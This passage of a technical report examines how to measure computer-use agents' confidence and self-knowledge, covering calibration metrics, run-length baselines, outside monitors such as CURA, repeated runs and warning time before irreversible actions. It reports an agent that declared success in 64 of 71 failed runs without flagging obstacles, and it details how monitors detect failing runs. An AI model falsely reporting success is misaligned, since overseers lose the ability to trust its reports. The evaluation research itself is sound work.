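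The last step is to compare how much each agent's results change between familiar and novel software. If the novel items have smaller targets, subtracting one agent's change from another's removes the part of the effect that is equal for both. It doesn't remove the whole effect, because small targets may hurt an agent that gets less visual detail (because its harness shrinks the screenshot, for example) much more than the others.

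### Two agents compared

Suppose agents C and D each make 50 clicks in each of 50 familiar and 50 novel programs. Each agent uses two confidence levels in any one program. To keep the arithmetic simple, all programs of the same kind give the same counts.

| Per program | C, familiar | C, novel | D, familiar | D, novel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher confidence level | 95% | 45% | 90% | 90% |
| Right / wrong clicks at that level | 36 / 2 | 10 / 15 | 36 / 5 | 18 / 15 |
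| Lower confidence level | 75% | 35% | 40% | 40% |
| Right / wrong clicks at that level | 9 / 3 | 10 / 15 | 4 / 5 | 2 / 15 |

In the full results below, the last three rows are assumed because the counts don't determine them. ECE is the average gap between confidence and accuracy.

| | C, familiar | C, novel | C, change | D, familiar | D, novel | D, change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 40% | −50 | 80% | 40% | −40 |
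| Mean confidence | 90% | 40% | −50 | 81% | 73% | −8 |
| Overconfidence, points | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 33 | +32 |
| ECE | 0.00 | 0.05 | +0.05 | 0.03 | 0.33 | +0.30 |
| AUROC within programs | 0.70 | 0.50 | −0.20 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 |
| The same, matched items | 0.68 | 0.50 | −0.18 | 0.69 | 0.70 | +0.01 |
| Item features only | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0 | 0.62 | 0.61 | −0.01 |
| Item features and confidence | 0.73 | 0.62 | −0.11 | 0.74 | 0.73 | −0.01 |

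Pooled over all the programs, AUROC is 0.79 for C and 0.70 for D, but C's advantage comes entirely from being less confident in novel software as a whole. Within a novel program, C's confidence predicts its errors no better than guessing, and an outsider who looked only at the items would predict them better. An evaluator who reported only the pooled AUROC and the calibration error would wrongly conclude that C has better self-knowledge than D.

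D's confidence hardly changes in novel software, and D is badly overconfident there, but it still ranks its right clicks above its wrong ones as well as it does in familiar programs. Skill can't explain this difference between the agents, because both get 40% of their clicks right in novel software. The change in within-program AUROC from familiar to novel software differs between the agents by 0.20, with a margin of error of about ±0.05 if all clicks are independent. In real data the programs would differ from one another, so resampling whole programs would give a wider margin.

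Which agent is safer depends on the harness. With a fixed threshold of 80% confidence, C carries out no clicks in novel software, while D carries out 33 of every 50 and gets 15 of those wrong. But if the agent has to work in novel software and a person can check 17 of every 50 clicks, D is the better choice. Checking D's 17 least confident clicks would catch 15 of its 30 errors, whereas checking 17 of C's would catch about ten, because C's confidence doesn't help the person find the errors. D's overconfidence is also easier to correct than C's fault, because it only needs recalibration.

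### Controlling exposure directly

All these comparisons depend on a guess about which programs appeared in a model's training data. A direct test would control which programs appear there and measure the model's confidence, but no published study appears to do both.

Some teams have controlled part of an agent's exposure to software and measured its success. *OS-Helix* (2026) trained a computer-use agent with and without data from nine kinds of application related to those in OSWorld. Its success rate was 62.75% with the data and 62.31% without. *SecAgent* (2026) trained a phone agent with and without data from four apps. The version trained without that data still scored 97.6% on one accuracy measure in Rednote, one of the four apps. In both cases, the underlying model may have learned about the programs before this training, which could explain why leaving out the data made so little difference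 in *OS-Helix*.

Programs written for the test avoid that problem. An evaluator could generate 100 programs, split them randomly in half, and train one copy of an open model on each half. Both copies would attempt the same new items in all 100 programs. Each item would come from a program familiar to one copy and novel to the other, so target size, instruction wording and label quality would be the same for familiar and novel software. Jin and colleagues ran a similar experiment, training a small model on either OSWorld's programs or generated ones, but they compared only success rates.

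If each copy's AUROC within programs were lower in the half it hadn't trained on, unfamiliarity would be the cause. Part of the drop could still come from lower skill, so the evaluator would also need to compare items on which the two copies are about equally accurate. The result would apply to models small enough for an evaluator to train, and to familiarity acquired from a few hundred or thousand runs, which may differ from what a large model learns from years of manuals and screenshots.

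## Measuring self-knowledge over whole tasks

Each click in a run changes the screen the agent sees next, so one error can spoil everything after it. Suppose the clerk asks the agent to archive order 214, but the agent opens order 241. It then opens the right menu, chooses "archive" and confirms. Each later click is sensible for the screen in front of the agent, but the agent archives the wrong order. *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (Wei, Ni and colleagues, 2026) calls this "silent semantic drift". It also describes stalls, in which an agent loops or repeats actions that change nothing.

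Other errors do no lasting harm because the agent undoes them. If an agent gets 95% of its clicks right, makes its errors independently and never undoes one, it completes 36% of tasks that take 20 clicks. If it notices and undoes half of its errors, it completes 60%, and if it undoes four fifths of them, 82%. An evaluator therefore can't work out how likely a run is to succeed from the agent's confidence in each click alone, and needs a separate confidence score and label for the whole run.

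### Claims of success in failed runs

In their study of the monitor CURA, Kumar and colleagues compared an agent's final claims with its results on 361 OSWorld tasks. The agent used one model, qwen3.7-plus, in three roles. The model first checked whether the task was feasible, then wrote a plan, and then, as the executor, carried it out. The executor had one tool for declaring the task done and another for declaring it failed.

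The agent solved 290 tasks and failed 71. Of the failed runs, 64 ended with a claim of success, six ran out of steps, and a content filter stopped one. The executor never used the failure tool in about 9,100 calls to the model, and in 61 of the 64 false claims it mentioned no obstacle.

In all, the executor claimed success 331 times and was right 267 times, or 81%. The agent solved 80% of the tasks, so a claim of success barely raised the chance that a task had been solved. Claims were also less reliable in longer runs. They were right 88% of the time when made within ten steps, but only 41% of the time after more than fifty.

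The executor's written reasoning often recorded difficulty. In one failed run, it wrote that it might be toggling the same checkboxes repeatedly, and later declared the task done. Kumar and colleagues searched the reasoning for sixteen phrases chosen in advance, such as "not working" and "try again". At least one appeared in 83% of the failed runs and 45% of the successful ones. Longer runs are more likely to contain such phrases, but failed runs also had more of them per ten calls (3.5 compared with 1.1). The list includes ordinary planning words such as "alternative" and "instead of", so not every match expresses doubt.

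These results don't show that the model was unable to report failure, because its prompt reserved the failure tool for unrecoverable errors and told it not to second-guess the feasibility check. That check wrongly passed seven infeasible tasks. In four of them, the executor wrote that the task was infeasible but then deferred to the check. An evaluator should repeat such a test with a prompt that makes it equally easy to declare success or failure.

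The feasibility check did better, refusing 20 of the 27 infeasible tasks and none of the feasible ones. Its false-continue rate was therefore 26% and its false-refusal rate was zero. The same model could evidently recognize many impossible tasks when its job was to look for them, much as GPT-5 did in the tests by Huang and colleagues. On 14 tasks, however, the check used up its 20 turns without reaching a verdict. It passed these tasks as feasible by default, and the executor received no sign that the check had been unable to decide.

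Kumar and colleagues ran the same tasks with a weaker agent, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, and report that it declared failure 142 times. They conclude that the more capable agent had become less willing to report trouble. But the weaker agent claimed success in 214 runs and reached the 100-step limit in 147. Those two groups account for all 361 tasks, so the 142 declarations of failure probably came from runs that had reached the limit. The software may simply record running out of steps as a declaration of failure.

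### Longer runs fail more often

CURA monitors the agent from outside, using logs and screenshots. It combines eight signals, including the number of tokens the executor writes, the number of steps, the phrases above, and how unusual each step looks compared with steps from successful runs. Its AUROC for telling successful runs from failed ones was 0.828, which was not significantly higher than the 0.802 for the token count alone (p = 0.10). CURA's AUROC was also 0.802 in a stricter analysis, where the team refitted every part of the monitor and selected the signals again without using the test runs.

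The token count predicts failure because failed runs are longer, with a median of 23 steps compared with 10 for successful runs. Wei and colleagues found that failed runs were 2.8 times as long as successful ones for EvoCUA-8B and 2.5 times for Qwen3-VL-8B. Hard tasks take more steps and fail more often, and an agent that is stuck keeps going. Neither requires the agent to know that anything is wrong, so any confidence score for a run has to beat a baseline that uses only length.

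Dropping the token and step counts from a monitor doesn't remove the effect of length. Kumar and colleagues dropped both counts and still got an AUROC of 0.808, but their signals include the most unusual step in the run, and a run with more steps has more chances to contain a very unusual one.

Before the executor's first action, signals from the feasibility check predicted the outcome with an AUROC of 0.69. Adding signals from the plan raised this to 0.74, and adding the first 15 steps raised it to 0.81. The early signals mostly reflect effort, and the number of tokens written during the feasibility check reached 0.69 by itself. The 20 correct refusals also count as successes and are easy to recognize. If the monitor ranked all of them as safest, excluding them would lower the feasibility-check AUROC to about 0.67. An outsider can therefore partly predict failure before anything on the computer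 has changed, but this doesn't show that the agent itself expects to fail.

Several other signals carried little or no information. Token probabilities, which work fairly well for single clicks, predicted nothing about the run beyond its length. A model that judged whether a single screenshot violated expectations had an AUROC of 0.497. Adding a numerical summary of the executor's reasoning to other signals lowered their combined AUROC from 0.748 to 0.738. No signal reliably distinguished failures that a better plan would fix from other failures (AUROC 0.44 to 0.59).

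A monitor is more useful if it raises an alarm while the agent is still working. At each step, CURA adds up how far six signals depart from their usual values in successful runs, subtracts 0.5, and adds the result to a running total that can't fall below zero. The total soon falls back after a single odd step but keeps growing if the trouble continues. The alarm goes off when the total reaches a threshold, which the team set using successful runs to limit false alarms. The table shows the share of failed runs that set off this alarm and each of two simpler ones.

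| Limit on false alarms | CURA | Token count | Number of steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 24% | 27% | 18% |
| 10% | 41% | 34% | 34% |
| 20% | 56% | 38% | 47% |

CURA did better than both simple alarms at the two looser limits, but with 71 failures, a seven-point lead is only about five runs. The comparison slightly disadvantages CURA, because only its figures come from tests on new successful runs.

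CURA mostly missed failures that ended quickly. At the 10% limit, it detected 17 of the 28 failures in tasks that involved several programs, but only 2 of the 9 in the browser and none of the 5 in the word processor and media player. In one word-processing task, the executor followed its plan correctly, but the plan was based on wrong assumptions about style and would have scored 0.29. With the right content in the plan, the same executor scored 0.99. It worked just as smoothly with the wrong plan, so nothing in its behavior distinguished the two runs.

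### Combining the confidence of single steps

If an agent states its confidence at every step, the evaluator can score the run by the last value, or by the mean, minimum or product of all the values. If every step has to succeed and errors are independent, the product is the probability that the whole run succeeds. But it falls with every additional step. An agent that states 90% each time gets a product of 0.35 after 10 steps and 0.04 after 30. The minimum also tends to fall as runs get longer, though less sharply. If each step has a 5% chance of a low value, a run of 10 steps has a 40% chance of containing one, and a run of 30 steps has a 79% chance.

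In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, Matsnev (2026) compared these four rules on three test sets: WebShop, a simulated shop; ALFWorld, a household described in text; and REAL, a set of simulated websites. Matsnev then replaced the stated confidences with random numbers between 0 and 1 and multiplied them, and separately used one divided by the number of steps as the score. The table shows the AUROCs for GPT-5.1 when the prompt asked it to rate, at each step, its confidence in its action and how unclear the user's request was.

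| Score for the run | WebShop | ALFWorld | REAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last confidence | 0.902 | 0.940 | 0.733 |
| Mean | 0.873 | 0.639 | 0.857 |
| Minimum | 0.855 | 0.616 | 0.810 |
| Product | 0.879 | 0.900 | 0.657 |
| Product of random numbers | 0.814 | 0.940 | 0.521 |
| 1 / number of steps | 0.835 | 0.991 | 0.514 |

On ALFWorld, random numbers did slightly better than the product of the stated confidences, although the product's score looks excellent on its own. The number of steps alone did better than all four rules. This is presumably because a successful run ends as soon as the task is done, while a failed one continues until the steps run out, so a run's length nearly reveals whether it succeeded. The last stated confidence has the same weakness, because by then the agent may have seen that it is out of steps.

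All four rules score higher than length, by 0.02 to 0.07 on WebShop and by more on REAL. But the REAL figures come from fewer than 20 successful runs, so each has a margin of error of at least ±0.1. They also depend on the prompt. When the prompt asked only about confidence in the action and the model could not see its earlier answers, the four rules scored between 0.42 and 0.56 on REAL.

Matsnev's formula takes the T-th root of the product, where T is the number of steps. This would remove most of the effect of length, but the published results fit the plain product. The T-th root of the product of T random numbers between 0 and 1 averages between 0.37 and 0.50 for any T. With the simpler prompt, however, random numbers on ALFWorld had a calibration error of 0.565, almost equal to the success rate of 57.5%, which implies that the scores were close to zero. Anyone who repeats the comparison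 should report results with and without the root.

No rule was best on all three test sets, and the choice of rule often mattered more than the choice of prompt. Evaluators should therefore pick a rule in a pilot and keep it for the main test. In the main test, they should also include a score based only on run length and check whether confidence still separates successes from failures among runs of similar length.

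In *From Sequence to Structure*, Ma, Cao and colleagues (2026) introduce RUPA, a more elaborate way to combine step scores. It links each step to the earlier ones it depends on, for example because it repeats an action or responds to an error message, and passes uncertainty along these links. They tested it with six open models on customer service, terminal and research tasks, none of them in graphical interfaces. With one of the models, MiniMax-M2.7, RUPA had an average AUROC of 0.718, compared with 0.694 for the best earlier method. The average fell to 0.681 when the links were random, so the structure of the links seems to matter. But they didn't compare RUPA with run length, and repeated actions are common in long, failing runs, so RUPA may partly be measuring length.

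Ma and colleagues also tested RUPA on unfinished runs, cutting some after a fixed number of steps and others after a fixed percentage of their steps. Only the fixed-number cuts are a fair test of early warning, because the length of a percentage cut reveals how long the full run will be. For example, if the first 20% of a run is 10 steps, the full run is 50 steps.

Asking for confidence at every step may also make the agent worse at its task. Matsnev compared three prompts over five models and five test sets. Agents succeeded 28.6% of the time with the simplest prompt, 27.8% when they could also see their earlier confidence reports, and 27.0% when they had to rate the clarity of the request as well. Matsnev attributes the decline to the extra demands on the model's reasoning. That is plausible, but differences this small could be chance, and GPT-5.1 did better with the second prompt than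 with the first on both WebShop and ALFWorld. The third prompt also required agents to ask for clarification when they rated a request as unclear, which may have interrupted some runs needlessly. All three prompts asked for confidence, so the study can't show the full effect of asking.

### Doubt across runs and within one run

An agent may be less confident on hard tasks without noticing when a particular run goes wrong. To distinguish these two abilities, an evaluator needs several judgments from the same run, each with its own label. In *EmbodiedMonitor*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected such judgments from embodied agents, which control a body in a simulated home rather than operating a computer. Eight models each attempted 100 tasks, using first-person images and a list of visible objects. The simulator sometimes made an action fail or undid earlier progress, for instance by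 making the agent drop a mop.

Before each action, the agent stated which of the task's requirements it had met so far and which it expected to have met by the end. It also stated whether its last action had helped, changed nothing or undone progress. It gave a confidence for each answer. The team calculated AUROC for all the answers together and then separately for each run that contained both right and wrong answers. The table shows averages over the eight models.

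| Judgment | AUROC, pooled over runs | AUROC within one run |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements met so far | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Effect of the last action | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| Requirements met at the end | 0.75 | 0.78 |

For the effect of the last action, all eight models scored lower within runs than when pooled across runs. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 0.50 within runs, so its confidence did not help identify its errors. For the final result, five of the eight scored higher within runs, including DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which scored 0.74 when pooled and 0.87 within runs.

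Part of that within-run success may come from confidence rising over time. Forecasts became more accurate as runs went on, so a model that grew more confident with every step would tend to be more confident when it was right. An evaluator can check for this by using the step number as a baseline. The pooled and within-run figures also cover somewhat different runs, because within-run AUROC is undefined when a run's reports are all right or all wrong.

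Yang and colleagues also measured how errors in judging progress affect a model's forecasts of completion. One model picked up a mop and correctly reported progress. The simulator then made it drop the mop, and the model reported with 99% confidence that nothing had changed. When models wrongly reported progress and revised their forecasts at the same time, predicted completion rose by an average of 30.6 percentage points, while forecast accuracy fell by 27.3 points.

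OSWorld gives only one verdict per run, so it can't be used to compute an AUROC within a run. To do that, an evaluator would have to divide each task into requirements that a script can check after every step. If the task is to archive order 214, the requirements might be that the right order is open, that its status is "archived" and that the stock records are unchanged. The last requirement is important because it is met at the start and the agent can violate it later.

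### The same task can pass and fail

An agent that solves a task once may fail it on the next attempt. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) ran Agent S3, based on GPT-5, ten times on each OSWorld task. It solved about 78% of tasks at least once but only about 36% all ten times.

| Agent | Average success per run | Tasks solved in all three runs |
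|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.2% | 61.2% |
| Agent S3 with GPT-5 | 57.6% | 45.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 50.8% | 35.7% |

Repeated runs turn a pass or fail label into a success rate. If an agent solves a task in c of n runs, its estimated success rate is c/n. The chance that k runs all succeed is estimated by the share of all possible sets of k runs that contain only successes:

Pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

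Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. If an agent solves a task in six of ten runs, its success rate is 60%, and its Pass^3 is 20/120, or 17%.

A success rate is a fairer standard for confidence stated before a run. If an agent gives a task a 60% chance and solves it in six of ten runs, it judged the task well, although a single run would have made it look too confident or not confident enough. For a stated confidence q, a true success rate p and a result y of 1 or 0, the expected squared error is

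E[(q − y)²] = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The first term is the agent's error of judgment, and the second is chance. With n runs and an estimated success rate p̂, the evaluator can estimate the second term as p̂(1 − p̂) × n/(n − 1) and subtract it from the average squared error. Suppose the agent had stated a 90% chance of success for the task that it solved six times out of ten. The average squared error is 0.33, of which about 0.27 is chance and the remaining 0.06 is the error of judgment.

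Chance also limits the AUROC that any forecast can reach. Suppose that out of 100 tasks, an agent always solves 36, never solves 22, and solves the other 42 half the time, which is close to Agent S3's results. If each task were run once, even a forecaster who knew which tasks were in each group would have an AUROC of only about 0.91. An evaluator who didn't know this might blame the missing 0.09 on poor self-knowledge.

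The limit doesn't apply to confidence stated during or after a run, because the agent can then use what happened in the run. That confidence should be scored against that run's result. The most direct test compares successful and failed runs of the same task, as Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues did for coding agents. This removes differences in task difficulty, though failed runs may still be longer. Only tasks that the agent sometimes completes and sometimes fails can be used, which would be about 42% of tasks for Agent S3.

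Removing the randomness from a model's output doesn't make its runs identical. When Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues did this for UI-TARS-1.5-7B, its average success rate was 29.0%, but it solved only 20.5% of tasks in all three runs. Changing the desktop's appearance in ways that didn't affect the task lowered the share of tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved every time from 61.2% to 55.7%.

Unclear instructions are another cause. After the team rewrote the instructions to state what the scoring script would check, the share of tasks that Agent S3 solved in all three runs rose from 45.4% to 57.6%. An agent that followed a reasonable reading of the original instructions may have been right to be confident, even if the script marked the task as failed. Evaluators should clarify the instructions before measuring confidence, unless they want to test whether the agent notices ambiguity.

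Repetition also matters for judging interventions. Kumar and colleagues reran 70 of their failed tasks and brought in a stronger model only when CURA's alarm went off. This happened in 38 runs, and 23 of the 70 tasks succeeded. When the stronger model planned every task, 23 also succeeded. But the researchers note that 13 changed results in each version are consistent with ordinary variation between runs. A third group, rerun without help, would have shown how many tasks succeed on a second attempt.

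Running each task several times is affordable for many agents. In the CURA study, a run cost about $0.13 on average, so running all 361 tasks ten times would cost about $470.

### Warning time

A warning is most useful before the agent does something it can't undo. At the 10% limit, CURA's alarm went off a median of 31 steps before the end of the failed runs it detected. Because Kumar and colleagues counted back from the end of the run, the alarm could still have come too late to stop the agent from sending a payment or overwriting a file.

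A better measure counts back from the first harmful step the agent can't reverse. Suppose a run in the warehouse program lasts 40 steps, and at step 12 the agent clicks the arrow icon and records goods that never arrived, and nobody can delete the record.

| First doubt | Steps before the end | Steps before the harmful click | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 9 | 31 | 3 | In time |
| Step 12, before the harness carries out the click | 28 | 0 | In time if the harness can block the click |
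| Step 13 | 27 | −1 | Too late |
| Step 39 | 1 | −27 | Too late |
| Never | – | – | Missed |

Measured from the end, the doubt at step 13 looks nearly as good as the doubt at step 9. For the warehouse, only the earlier one is of any use. The main result should therefore be

timely warning rate = runs with doubt before the harmful step / all runs with a harmful step

Warnings that come after the irreversible step may still help someone limit the damage, but evaluators should count them separately from successes. They should also keep a separate count of failed runs with no irreversible step, such as those in which the agent never finds the menu it needs, and measure warning time from the end of the run.

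To find the harmful step, two people should follow the labeling procedure for single actions and mark the first action that caused harm the agent could not have reversed with its tools. The evaluator also has to define doubt beforehand, for example as a stated confidence below 60%, a question to the user or a request to stop. The evaluator should separately count doubt that appears only in the agent's written reasoning, because it helps only if a person or a program reads it in time.

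An agent that expresses doubt at the first step of every run would have a perfect timely warning rate. The evaluator should therefore also report the false-alarm rate, which is how often successful runs contain a warning, and compare agents at the same false-alarm rate. False alarms reduce the number of solved tasks if the harness stops runs because of them. Kumar and colleagues calculated that stopping every run that raises an alarm, at a 10% false-alarm rate, would cut the executor's token use by 28% but lower the share of solved tasks from 80.3% to 72.3%.

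A step limit is again a useful baseline. In the CURA study, an alarm that went off at step 40 of any run caught 34% of failures, but it would have come too late to prevent a harmful click at step 12. If an agent's doubt tracks its errors, warnings based on that doubt should outperform the step limit by a wider margin when only timely warnings count than when all warnings count.

Warning time also depends on when the evaluator asks for confidence. Wei and colleagues argue that checking every step with a strong model is too expensive and checking only at the end is often too late. Their system checks at milestones, when the agent appears to have completed a meaningful part of the task, and they found this more effective than checking at fixed intervals. To test warning time, the evaluator should also ask for confidence before every action that might be irreversible.
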